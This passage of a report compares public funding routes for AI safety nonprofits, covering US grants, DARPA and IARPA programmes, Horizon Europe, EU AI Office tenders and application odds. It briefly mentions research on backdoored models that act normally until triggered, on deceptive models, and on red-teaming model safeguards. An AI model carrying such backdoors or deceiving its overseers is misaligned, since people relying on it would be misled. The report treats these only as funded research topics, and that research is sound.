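The usual way around these barriers is a subaward. A university applies as the lead, and its proposal gives the nonprofit a defined share of the research and the budget. If NSF approves, the university receives the grant, passes on the share for the nonprofit (the "subrecipient") and checks how the nonprofit spends it.

The university supplies a PI with an academic record and a grants office that knows NSF's rules, while the nonprofit can contribute something the university lacks, such as experience testing the newest AI models. The partnership also opens up programmes that a small organisation could hardly lead. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* offers awards of $16 million to $20 million, or about $4 million a year, which is more than the example organisation's entire spending. NSF's map of the institutes, *National AI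 Research Institutes* (2023), marks subawards separately from lead organisations such as the University of Oklahoma and the University of Texas at Austin.

Subawards can be small. Suppose a university won an $800,000 award over three years and gave the example organisation a quarter of it. The organisation would receive about $67,000 a year, which is 2.5% of its spending and less than a third of what it spends per employee. A subaward of this size may still be worth having as a first federal grant, since it gives the nonprofit a record to cite when it applies as a lead, but it does little to reduce its dependence on donors.

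Joining another organisation's bid can also prevent a nonprofit from submitting its own. Under the rules of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a researcher who appeared on a university's proposal could not appear on another at the same deadline. If the example organisation had only one person with the right expertise, it would have had to choose between leading a bid and joining one.

Partners can instead submit linked proposals, with each institution receiving its own award for its part of the project. NSF allowed this under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. The nonprofit deals directly with NSF and does not have to wait for a university to pass on its money, but it has to handle all the federal paperwork itself. Six of the 11 first-round projects involved more than one institution, but none of these partnerships included an independent nonprofit.

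### What NIST and CAISI offer

NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is the closest US counterpart to Britain's AISI, but it does not fund outside research on a similar scale. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but not grantmaking.

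NIST has three main arrangements for outside groups, and only cooperative agreements normally bring in money.

| Arrangement | Does NIST pay the nonprofit? | What the nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agreement | Yes | Funding for a project in which NIST takes an active part |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | No | Joint research, sometimes with access to NIST's staff and facilities |
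| Membership of the NIST AI Consortium | No | A part in developing measurement methods and standards |

The names "cooperative agreement" and "cooperative research and development agreement" (CRADA) are easy to confuse. A cooperative agreement is much like a grant, except that the agency shares in the work. Under a CRADA, federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not give money to the outside partner.

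CAISI signed a CRADA in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes open-source software that lets researchers analyse private data held by someone else without receiving a copy. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the partners will look for ways to test AI systems when the model, the data or the test questions have to stay secret. This work is useful for an evaluation nonprofit, but OpenMined has to pay its staff from other sources.

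Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* also describes CAISI as working mainly through research agreements and guest researchers rather than traditional grants. It calls a CRADA a credible signal to regulators, customers and investors, though Granted AI has a commercial interest in encouraging applicants.

The NIST AI Consortium is easier to enter. NIST set it up as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, then renamed it and widened its goals to include innovation and adoption. Nonprofits, companies and universities can send a letter of interest at any time, and NIST will probably review the letters twice a year, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. Selected organisations must sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST planned to restart the consortium's activities in earnest in August 2026, with six areas of work. One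 group is drafting tools for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements.

Membership takes staff time and brings in no money. Lending the consortium one person for a day a week would cost the example organisation about $45,000 a year, based on its average spending per employee. That may be good value for a nonprofit that aims to get its testing methods into official standards, but one that needs to meet its payroll would do better to spend the time on a funding application.

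NIST's newer AI projects are moving towards industrial uses. In August 2026 NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up AI innovation, and gave two of its projects to its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). If NIST offers outside awards through these centres, a nonprofit that can test AI for factories or power grids will have a better chance of winning one than a nonprofit that studies whether chatbots deceive their users.

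## Defence and intelligence research programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies. Both pay for work that overlaps with AI safety, such as finding out when a model will fail or how an enemy could tamper with it. Universities, companies and independent institutes all win their awards. But AI Forge, the DARPA programme closest to what safety nonprofits do, accepts only universities as lead applicants. Some people in the field also think safety researchers should refuse military money.

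### How DARPA runs a programme

A DARPA programme begins with a programme manager, usually a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for a few years to pursue a particular technical problem. The manager publishes a "broad agency announcement", which describes the problem and invites any promising approach. NSF mostly chooses among ideas that researchers propose, whereas a DARPA manager sets the goal first and then picks teams whose work will fit together. Britain's ARIA is a civilian agency that works in much the same way, so a nonprofit that likes this model doesn't have to go to a defence ministry to find it.

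DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) announces AIQ, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI model can and cannot do. One group of teams develops the theory, and another builds software to test it against large models. For single problems, the theory has to predict a model's test result to within 5%. The harder goals are to predict results for whole classes of problems and to work out in advance which type of model would suit a given class. Patrick Shafto, who manages the programme, argues that there is currently almost no way to predict how a model will perform in use (Shafto, in *Combining theory and benchmarks*).

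DARPA published the announcement on 4 June 2024 and gave applicants three weeks to send a two-page abstract. It promised each applicant a written reply that encouraged or discouraged a full proposal and gave reasons. Only applicants it encouraged could submit a full proposal, which was due by 13 August. This suits a small nonprofit because it can find out that its idea is unsuitable after writing two pages.

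AIQ has two phases of 18 months, each ending in an evaluation. DARPA commonly uses such evaluations to decide whether a team continues, so a winner cannot count on second-phase funding. The example organisation would have to stretch its 12-month project to three years to fit the programme. It would also have to budget for seven trips to Washington or San Diego, speak to DARPA every month and plan to host a three-day meeting for 40 people, more than three times the size of its staff.

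DARPA offered AIQ teams procurement contracts, cooperative agreements or "other transaction" agreements. A contract can be more generous than a grant. Kitware, a software company, has an AIQ contract on "cost plus fixed fee" terms, according to HigherGov's *HR001125CE017*, so DARPA pays its allowable costs plus an agreed fee. A nonprofit could add such a fee to its reserves, but its accounts would have to satisfy federal contracting rules.

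### Who has won the money

Kitware's contract is worth up to $3.7 million over three years, and HigherGov records 13 bids for it. According to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the company is building a toolkit to test other teams' theories on current AI models. DARPA had asked for expertise in AI evaluation, so METR or Apollo Research could plausibly have done the job. A contract of this size would bring the example organisation about £920,000 a year, or 46% of its current spending.

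One AIQ recipient, SRI International, is a nonprofit. This large research institute, which started as part of Stanford University, received $1.77 million in May 2025 (SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025)). SRI has done government research for decades, so its success is little evidence of how a newcomer with 12 staff would fare. AIQ also supported a Harvard researcher who worked on *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), a mathematical study of how models learn from examples in their prompts. None of these recipients is an independent AI safety organisation, but Kitware mentions "a large number of performer teams", so there could be one among the others.

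Another DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is more plainly military. In February 2026 DARPA made an award to a branch of the arms company BAE Systems, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a separate $4.7 million award made the same day. FAR.AI has relevant skills, but it would compete with contractors that already know the military's equipment.

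DARPA also runs smaller exploratory projects, which are a more realistic way for AI safety nonprofits to get its funding. According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency held two workshops in summer 2023 for about 200 people from companies, universities and government, and used their ideas to plan a set of "AI Exploration" opportunities.

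In 2026 DARPA paid AE Studio, a software and alignment research company, to run AICRAFT, a project aimed directly at alignment researchers. AE Studio planned to choose six researchers with risky, untested ideas and lend each of them an engineering team for two weeks, with a possible three-month extension for the most promising pilot. Each researcher would get $1,000 for about four hours of work. This lets a nonprofit's staff test an idea at little cost, but the payment is too small to fund a salary.

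IARPA has funded research on hidden backdoors in AI models and on the weaknesses of language models. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. Safety researchers concerned about deceptive models face a similar difficulty. In 2019, Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, estimated that less than 1% of spending on AI development went towards fixing its security vulnerabilities (Strout (2019), in *The 3 major security threats to AI*).

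### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge in June 2026, working with CAISI. NSF describes 15 research challenges in three areas:

- interpretability, which means making the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people
- control, which covers both evidence that today's models stay within set limits and ways to keep people in charge of more capable ones
- adversarial robustness, or keeping a system working as intended while somebody attacks it.

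These are standard topics in AI safety. FAR.AI works on robustness, for example, and Redwood Research is best known for its work on control. But neither could lead an AI Forge project. DARPA's *AI Forge* says the research will be "university-led". DARPA addressed its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), to US universities, including military academies, and received nearly 130 responses. The first call for proposals kept this restriction, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website.

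Riverside Research administers the scheme. It is a "national security nonprofit" that also develops radar sensors for DARPA (Riverside Research (2026)), not an AI safety organisation.

Matthew Marge, the programme manager, wants to combine the computing power of the leading AI companies with the basic research and young talent of universities. This explains why he wants universities involved, but it is a weak reason to exclude independent laboratories that already specialise in these problems.

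A nonprofit may still be able to join a university's team, because universities can include subawards, consultants and industry partners if Riverside Research approves them. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, so the nonprofit first has to persuade a university to submit their joint idea. However, a researcher can co-lead any number of proposals, which is much easier on a small team than the limit in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

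DARPA first described projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first round capped awards at $1.5 million, including labour and overhead but not computing, which applicants had to estimate separately. If a university won the maximum and passed a quarter of it to the example organisation, the organisation would receive $375,000 (about £280,000), or 56% of its project's full cost. The money would pass from DARPA to Riverside Research, then to the university and then to the nonprofit, and each step would add an agreement to negotiate.

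The AI companies' role could also deter some nonprofits. Eight companies helped define the research challenges, and the forum that will "fund, guide and manage" the projects includes industry. An organisation with a rule like METR's against industry money would want to know what the companies contribute and how much say they have over the research.

The first round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. Further calls should come about every six months, and DARPA and NSF plan to revisit the list of challenges just as often. Nonprofits could ask the agencies to reconsider who may lead a project when they revisit the list.

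### Publication, nationality and secrecy

Much of the military research that DARPA funds is open. "Fundamental research" is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to work whose results are restricted for commercial or security reasons. DARPA did not expect to limit publication of fundamental research under AIQ. It encouraged open-source software and expected all the work to be unclassified, so researchers should not have needed security clearances.

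The government alone decides whether a project counts as fundamental research. If DARPA likes a proposal but judges that it is not fundamental, the applicant must change the plan or accept restrictions. A subcontractor's part of a project can count as fundamental even when the lead organisation's does not, and vice versa, so a nonprofit that joins a defence contractor's bid should check the status of its own part before signing. An organisation that exists to warn the public about dangerous AI behaviour might have good reason to refuse money that lets the government block publication.

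Whether research counts as fundamental also matters for foreign staff. American export controls can treat showing restricted technology to a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the United States, but they largely exempt fundamental research. AIQ was open to foreign organisations that complied with export laws and security rules, so the example organisation could have applied from Britain. DARPA also checks key staff on fundamental research grants and cooperative agreements for undue foreign influence.

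AI Forge is stricter about nationality, although it too funds fundamental research. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Someone on an H-1B work visa can be a technical lead, but every non-citizen participant, including permanent residents, must file extra forms and identity documents. Safety nonprofits recruit internationally, so some would be unable to name their best-qualified researcher as co-lead.

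DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle classified work, but did not say that AI Forge would involve any. A nonprofit that joins a team should find out what would happen to its staff and its right to publish if the research later became classified.

### The argument over military money

Judd Rosenblatt and Cameron Berg of AE Studio made the most direct case for defence funding in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion piece. They argued that private laboratories neglect security problems with little commercial value, and that the government should fund research on them directly, as it once did with cryptography. The DARPA (2026) report behind AI Forge makes a similar point about problems with no immediate commercial payoff. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, also treats alignment as a national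 security concern, so the idea has support beyond the organisations that hope to receive the money. AE Studio is one of those organisations, as its later work on AICRAFT shows.

Rosenblatt and Berg also wanted the Pentagon to require alignment research in its large AI contracts, some of which have ceilings of $200 million. This requirement could pay for a lot of safety work, but the AI companies that hold the contracts would probably do most of it themselves. Direct funding would do more for nonprofits, but only if they were allowed to apply.

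DARPA funding is attractive partly because the awards are large. Kitware's contract is nearly three times the Alignment Project's maximum grant. DARPA's technical ambition is also attractive, because few funders would pay for three years of work on mathematical guarantees that may turn out to be impossible. DARPA also seems to care less than NSF about academic careers. The AIQ announcement asked for relevant expertise, and its first criterion was scientific merit. The second was the project's contribution to DARPA's mission, including whether the results could reach users in a way that would "enhance U.S. defense". A nonprofit uncomfortable with that aim will find it hard to write a convincing proposal.

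Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist, objected to AICRAFT on moral grounds. He considers militaries the worst possible misusers of AI, and he compared the project to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference. He argued that making an AI system obey a military does not make it safe, because the military may want it to do terrible things. Supporters of AICRAFT replied that it is basic science. They also argued that the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, and that the systems will be less reliable without their help.

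This reply is fairly persuasive for open research such as AIQ, whose results anyone can use, including people who want to restrain military AI. It is weaker for a programme like SABER, which if successful would mainly make a weapon or battlefield system more dependable. It also does not show that any particular nonprofit should take part, since DARPA can usually find another team.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have replaced established safety engineering with vague new methods and terms, which makes it easier to put AI into military use with lower safety standards. On this view, a nonprofit could do harm by testing a military system badly, because its good reputation would reassure officials who should have demanded stronger evidence. AIQ's search for guarantees partly answers this criticism, but a short evaluation of a chatbot for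 military planners would not.

Some arguments for defence money may put safety nonprofits off. Rosenblatt and Berg wrote that alignment research speeds up AI capabilities and that whoever solves alignment problems will win the race with China. Many people joined the field to slow that race down. A nonprofit that hopes to advise several governments, or to work with Chinese researchers, might also lose some of their trust if it is known for making AI serve "American strategic objectives".

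Staff may object too. Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew it. A small nonprofit is more vulnerable to such a dispute. If two of the example organisation's 12 employees resigned over a DARPA award, it would lose a sixth of its staff, perhaps including the people it had promised would do the work. Its managers would be wise to ask staff before sending even a two-page abstract.

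## European Union research funding

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, runs from 2021 to 2027. *EU, India conclude horizon europe association negotiations* (Raj, 2026) puts its budget at €93.5 billion. A small nonprofit can apply, but for most research grants it needs partners in at least two other countries. Projects must focus exclusively on civil applications, so the programme may suit organisations that refuse defence money.

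### Work programmes, calls and topics

The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes work programmes that describe the research it wants to fund. Each work programme is divided into calls, and each call into topics. A proposal has to fit one of these topics. The main work programme for 2026 and 2027 is worth €14 billion, according to era.gv.at's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025). Most of the AI topics are in Cluster 4, which covers digital technology, industry and space.

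Every topic specifies a type of project. Three types matter most to a safety nonprofit:

- Research and innovation actions produce new knowledge or explore whether a new technology is feasible. The example organisation's project would belong here.
- Innovation actions pay for prototypes, pilots and large-scale testing of products. Nonprofits can claim 100% of their direct costs and companies only 70%.
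- Coordination and support actions pay for networks, events and some policy studies, but usually not for research. One organisation can apply alone.

Evaluators score proposals on excellence, impact and the quality of the work plan. Each participant lists up to five achievements and five earlier projects as evidence of its competence. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) accept widely used datasets and software as achievements, as well as publications. This should help an organisation known for its model evaluations. In some two-stage calls, applicants must leave their names out of the ten-page first proposal, so a famous university's name gives it no advantage over an unknown nonprofit until the second stage.

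The Commission funds a winning proposal more or less as written. Unlike AISI, it does not help shortlisted applicants improve their budgets, so a mistake can last for the whole project.

To be eligible for funding, research organisations in the EU and associated countries, including private ones, must have a gender equality plan when they sign the grant. Top management must approve and publish the plan, and the organisation must train staff and report data at least every two years. Non-governmental and civil society organisations are exempt, which probably covers campaign groups. A nonprofit that calls itself a research institute would probably need a plan, even with only 12 staff.

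### Money for trustworthy AI

In January 2026 the Commission opened two Cluster 4 calls worth €307.3 million, roughly ten times the size of the Alignment Project, assuming €1.15 to the pound. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026) reported that €221.8 million of the EU money was for trustworthy AI services, data services and the EU's "strategic autonomy", meaning its ability to manage without foreign technology.

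Only part of the €221.8 million is for AI, because the call also covers robotics, quantum technologies, photonics and virtual worlds. HaDEA, the EU agency that manages Cluster 4 grants, counts 18 digital topics in 2026, with an average of about €17 million per topic. One topic can fund several projects, so that average is not the size of a typical grant.

A separate call offers €90 million for trustworthy AI in scientific fields such as advanced materials. An organisation that studies how scientific AI systems fail could contribute to a funded project, but the call's main goal is to get more scientists using AI.

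Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants on EU digital funding, puts the budget for digital topics at €678.3 million across 2026 and 2027. It counts 20 calls in 2026 and 13 in 2027.

"Trustworthy AI" is a much broader label than AI safety and can cover privacy, fairness and ordinary reliability. The Commission tends to pair it with building European products and getting businesses to use them. A nonprofit that tests whether models can resist human control would have to find a funding topic where this work helps deliver something else, such as a certified industrial system. The Alignment Project had far less money, but all of it went to problems that AI safety nonprofits already work on.

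Project size may be another obstacle. The 2026–27 programme favours larger projects, according to Innovation News Network's *EU unveils €14bn Horizon Europe work programme to drive AI, decarbonisation*, although some topics are designed for newcomers and small companies. The example organisation's £500,000 project would cost about €575,000, or 14% of the budget of a €4 million project. That would be enough for the organisation to run one part of the research but not to set its direction.

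### Finding partners in three countries

A research or innovation action normally needs at least three independent organisations, each from a different country. At least one must be in an EU member state, and the others can be in member states or in associated countries, which have agreements with the EU to take part in Horizon Europe. The example organisation in Britain could apply with a German university and a Dutch software company, but not with just a Swiss university and a Norwegian institute, because none of those three is in the EU.

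One partner acts as coordinator and signs the grant agreement for the group, and the other partners then join it. The coordinator deals with the Commission, receives and distributes the money, organises meetings and compiles the reports. Each of the other partners is responsible for its own tasks and budget, and sends its technical and financial reports to the coordinator.

A Horizon partner is a full party to the grant, with its own rights and obligations. This gives a small partner a stronger position than a subaward from an American university would. But the partner still gets its money through the coordinator, so a slow finance office at the coordinating university can leave a nonprofit short of cash.

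The partners usually also sign a consortium agreement among themselves, which covers intellectual property and how to settle disputes. The Commission does not normally ask to see it. A safety nonprofit can use this agreement to establish who may publish a finding that embarrasses another partner, especially if that partner sells the AI system under test.

An organisation can also take part without being a full partner, either by working as a subcontractor or by applying for a grant from a funded project. Where a topic allows such regranting, the project must advertise its call for at least two months and publish the results. Regranting can suit newcomers because they can apply for a small grant without first assembling an international consortium. However, the project's partners choose what to support, so the money is only useful to a safety nonprofit if their interests overlap with its own.

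### The financial check on coordinators

The Commission normally checks the coordinator's finances if the consortium requests €500,000 or more. The example organisation's share alone would exceed this, so almost any consortium it joined would meet the threshold. Public bodies are exempt, which is a good reason to let a public university coordinate.

A nonprofit that wants to coordinate a project has to submit documents such as its profit and loss account, its balance sheet and, where relevant, an auditor's report. The Commission calculates standard financial indicators from them and considers past deficits, revenue and dependence on EU funding. It can extend the check to other partners if it sees a need.

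If the example organisation coordinated the €4 million project, it would be responsible for distributing a grant worth nearly twice its yearly spending of about €2.3 million. If it spends donations as quickly as they arrive and keeps few reserves, its accounts may look weak even though its donors are loyal.

If a coordinator fails the check, the Commission can ask for more information, pay the advance in instalments, withhold it, require the consortium to choose another coordinator, or reject the whole proposal. Losing the advance would hurt every partner, so prospective partners have reason to look at a small coordinator's accounts before joining.

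A nonprofit that qualifies to coordinate a Horizon project may still not want to. The coordinator has to chase reports from other organisations for years, and a team of 12 might have to hire someone to do it. In return, the coordinator has more influence over the proposal and builds a record it can cite in later bids. For a first Horizon project, joining as an ordinary partner is usually safer.

### Actual costs or a lump sum

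The Commission pays for projects in two main ways. Under an actual-cost grant, partners claim what they spent on the project, plus a flat 25% of most direct costs for overhead. Under a lump-sum grant, the Commission agrees a fixed amount in advance and pays it when the partners complete the work.

Actual-cost grants require some arithmetic for staff. UKRO's *Horizon Europe Condensed* (2026), a guide from the UK Research Office in Brussels, sets out the formula. A full-time employee counts as 215 working days a year, so the daily rate is the yearly cost of employing that person divided by 215:

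daily rate = €86,000 ÷ 215 = €400

If this researcher spends 100 days on the project, the organisation can claim €40,000. It has to record the days worked, or record hours and convert them to days.

Since 2024, an organisation has also been able to request a single daily rate for all its staff, based on its average employment cost. This saves paperwork, but a nonprofit can lose money if its EU project employs its most expensive staff. If the average rate is €400 and a senior researcher costs €600 a day, the organisation loses €200 for each day that researcher works on the project. An organisation that switches back to individual rates cannot request the single rate again during Horizon Europe.

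Partners funded by a lump sum do not have to report what they spent, but they still need a detailed budget in the proposal to justify the amount. Innovation News Network reports that lump sums now cover half of the call budget.

If the example organisation finished its £500,000 project for £460,000, it could keep the remaining £40,000 under a lump-sum grant but not under an actual-cost grant. If the project cost £540,000, the organisation would normally have to cover the extra £40,000 itself under either system, because an actual-cost grant also has a maximum.

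The greater danger of a lump-sum grant is that a task goes unfinished. Under an actual-cost grant, the organisation can generally claim for work done on an incomplete task. Payment of a lump sum depends on completing the task, so the organisation could lose the payment for months of work if a researcher resigns halfway through.

Lump sums are also less flexible. Partners in an actual-cost project can move money between themselves, or from travel to salaries, without a formal amendment, as long as the planned work stays the same. Changing the amounts in a lump-sum grant requires an amendment. AI research often needs such changes because a new model can make a planned experiment out of date within months. A lump sum therefore suits a nonprofit with a predictable task, such as building a dataset, better than one doing exploratory research.

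### Joining from outside the EU

| Where the organisation is | Can it normally receive money? | Does it count towards the three countries? |
|---|---|---|
| EU member state | Yes | Yes, and the group needs at least one |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes |
| Canada or South Korea | Yes, in the part of the programme that includes Cluster 4 | Yes, in the same part |
| United States | No, with rare exceptions | No |

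British organisations can take part in all of the programme except the EIC Fund, which buys shares in companies and so is not relevant to charities. A British nonprofit can also coordinate a project. Swiss organisations have full access.

More countries are joining. UKRO lists Australia as associated from January 2027, and India finished negotiating its association in November 2026. Applicants from a country still negotiating can join a proposal, but the agreement must apply by the time the consortium signs its grant.

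American organisations have far fewer options. They can take part as "associated partners", who do some of the work but cannot charge any costs to the grant. The Commission can pay an American participant if the call allows it or if the Commission considers that participant essential. According to UKRO, a participant is essential if it brings expertise, data or infrastructure that the consortium cannot find in Europe. METR might be able to argue that its experience with the newest American models qualifies. But its partners would be taking a risk, because if the Commission disagreed, METR would have to work unpaid or drop out.

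An American nonprofit could instead set up a separate legal entity in Europe, but this may not work for topics that the Commission considers important to the EU's security or strategic interests. The Commission can exclude organisations controlled from ineligible countries from these topics. It can also restrict them to member states and a few named countries, so British and Swiss nonprofits should read each topic's conditions before starting a proposal.

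### Contracts from the AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the Commission, helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its tasks include evaluating the most capable general-purpose models. It buys some of the necessary research through tenders, which appear on the same website as Horizon calls but lead to service contracts instead of grants.

In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for help assessing large-scale risks from AI. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) describes six lots, on subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The tender was only about 1% of the size of the Horizon budget for digital topics in 2026 and 2027, but it matched the work of safety nonprofits far more closely than that budget did.

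FAR.AI won the lot on CBRN threats, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). It leads a consortium with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling and governance. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. Over three years, the group will hold workshops to model how people could misuse AI, develop tests for these scenarios and try to get around the safeguards of leading models. It will also brief the Commission on new developments. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

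FAR.AI did not publish the value of its contract. If all six lots were the same size, each would be worth €1.5 million. An equal split among six organisations over three years would give each about €83,000 a year, roughly the cost of one researcher. The real shares are probably unequal, but on this estimate even a prominent EU contract may pay for only a small part of a nonprofit's staff.

Nationality also matters less for contracts than for grants. FAR.AI is Californian, so it would normally receive nothing from a Horizon grant, but under the tender it can lead a consortium that the Commission pays for a service. Epoch and METR, which are also American, have worked for the AI Office too.

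As with other service contracts, the client decides what the work is. This may suit a safety nonprofit that wants its tests to influence how the EU enforces the law. But one that also wants to criticise the AI Office would have to consider how freely it could do so while the office was its client.

### The programme that starts in 2028

The Commission proposed the next Horizon Europe in July 2025. It would run from 2028 to 2034 with a budget of €175 billion, nearly twice the current one before adjusting for inflation. BILL, a service that summarises new legislation, says lump sums would be central to the programme, so nonprofits would find it harder to avoid the risk of unfinished tasks.

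The national governments, meeting in the Council of the European Union, agreed a partial position in June 2026. They left out the budget because it depends on a wider deal over all EU spending. The Council's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) describes a balance between topics chosen in advance and "bottom-up" projects, in which researchers propose the subject. More bottom-up funding would help safety nonprofits, whose work rarely fits the current topics neatly.

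Other changes could make the programme less attractive to AI safety nonprofits. The Council wants research to be "dual-use by design", meaning it could serve both civil and military purposes. A nonprofit with a rule against military work can now rely on Horizon's civil-only condition, but under the new programme it might have to check each project separately.

The Commission and the Council also want to tie collaborative research closely to a new European Competitiveness Fund. Christian Ehler, who leads the European Parliament's work on the main Horizon law, objects to letting the fund's governing bodies plan this part of the programme, according to era.gv.at's *Council agrees its position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026). He fears this would weaken research priorities. The AI calls are in this part, so the change could push them further towards industrial products and away from research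 on risks.

Parliament's research committee voted on its position on 10 November 2026, two months later than the Council had expected. The committee wants €200 billion for Horizon and a panel of at least 30 independent experts, some from civil society, to advise on priorities and help draft calls, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). Including someone on the panel who understands AI safety could help the field more than a modest budget increase, because nonprofits can apply only when a call includes a topic that fits their work.

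The committee voted 65 to 18 to open negotiations, but the full Parliament still had to approve this. The governments also had to agree on overall funding, which Parliament debated again in late November, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The new programme is due to start on 1 January 2028, but a nonprofit planning its income for that year cannot yet know which AI topics the programme will cover or how much money they will get.

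## The cost of applying and the chance of winning

An application can take weeks of staff time, which a nonprofit usually has to pay for out of donations, and most applications fail. On reasonable assumptions, applicants to the Alignment Project together spent about 100 working days for every grant AISI awarded.

### The odds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and 59% of those were funded, so the overall chance of winning was about 7.5%. AISI judged the first submissions on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability.

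The odds are often better at general research funders. Four schemes at two of UKRI's research councils funded 19% to 31% of applications around 2022–23, according to *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). NSF funded 22% to 24% of proposals in the early 2010s, according to *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015). But such averages can hide big changes within one field. NSF's success rate in astronomy fell from 50% in 2009 to 15% in 2012, so a nonprofit should check the latest rate for the programme it wants to enter.

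Newcomers' chance of winning may be lower than the published rate. Among 50 researchers in the American survey, 17 of the 35 who had recently won a federal grant won one in 2012, compared with only one of the 15 who had not. The sample is tiny, and the previous winners may have had better ideas. Still, most safety nonprofits have no record of winning public grants, so they would be unwise to assume an average chance.

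Applying repeatedly helps, but slowly. If each application has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of winning at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a 7.5% success rate, five applications give a 32% chance of winning at least one grant, and it takes nine for the chance to exceed 50%. At 23%, the average for the four British schemes, it takes three. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, but in practice an organisation whose work reviewers dislike will probably keep losing.

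There may also be no next round. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that applications for another round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, but it later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. A nonprofit that had started writing its proposal early would have had no round to submit it to.

### How long proposals take

The best-known measurement comes from Australia. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 285 researchers who had submitted 632 proposals for health research grants in March 2012. A new proposal took 38 working days on average and a resubmission 28. All 3,727 proposals in that round took about 550 working years, at a salary cost of AU$66 million, or 14% of the funder's budget. Applicants estimated their time from memory, but most did so soon after the deadline and before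 they knew the results, so disappointment should not have inflated the figures.

Von Hippel and von Hippel surveyed 195 American astronomers and psychologists. The average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and the other investigators 55 hours, or about 21 eight-hour days in total. In Britain, Pollitt and colleagues found that lead applicants spent a median of 25 days on the initial application. Only 11% of the people they contacted responded, so researchers with strong feelings about paperwork may be overrepresented.

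The Austrian study *Can’t We Do Better?* (Schweiger, 2023) surveyed applicants for energy research grants. Many worked at non-university institutes or companies, so their situation is closer to that of an independent nonprofit. A new proposal took about 50 working days. One of the calls had a success rate of about 17%, which implies roughly 300 working days for each winning proposal.

| Study | Working days per proposal | Success rate | Working days per award |
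|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues, Australia | 34 (new and resubmitted) | 21% | About 160 |
| von Hippel and von Hippel, United States | 21 | About 26% | About 80 |
| Pollitt and colleagues, Britain | 25 (lead applicant only) | 23% | About 110 |
| Schweiger, Austria | 50 | About 17% | About 300 |

European consortium bids also take a long time to write. Pollitt and colleagues cite a study of Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe, in which applicants spent 27 days on a single-stage application and 43 days on a multi-stage one.

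Extra time does not seem to improve the odds much. Neither the Australian nor the American survey found that researchers who spent longer on a proposal were more likely to win. Extra time may still help, since people with weaker ideas may need longer to make them presentable. But Herbert and colleagues calculated that any gain in the chance of success from ten more days was probably less than three percentage points. For the example organisation, ten days at £400 a day would cost £4,000.

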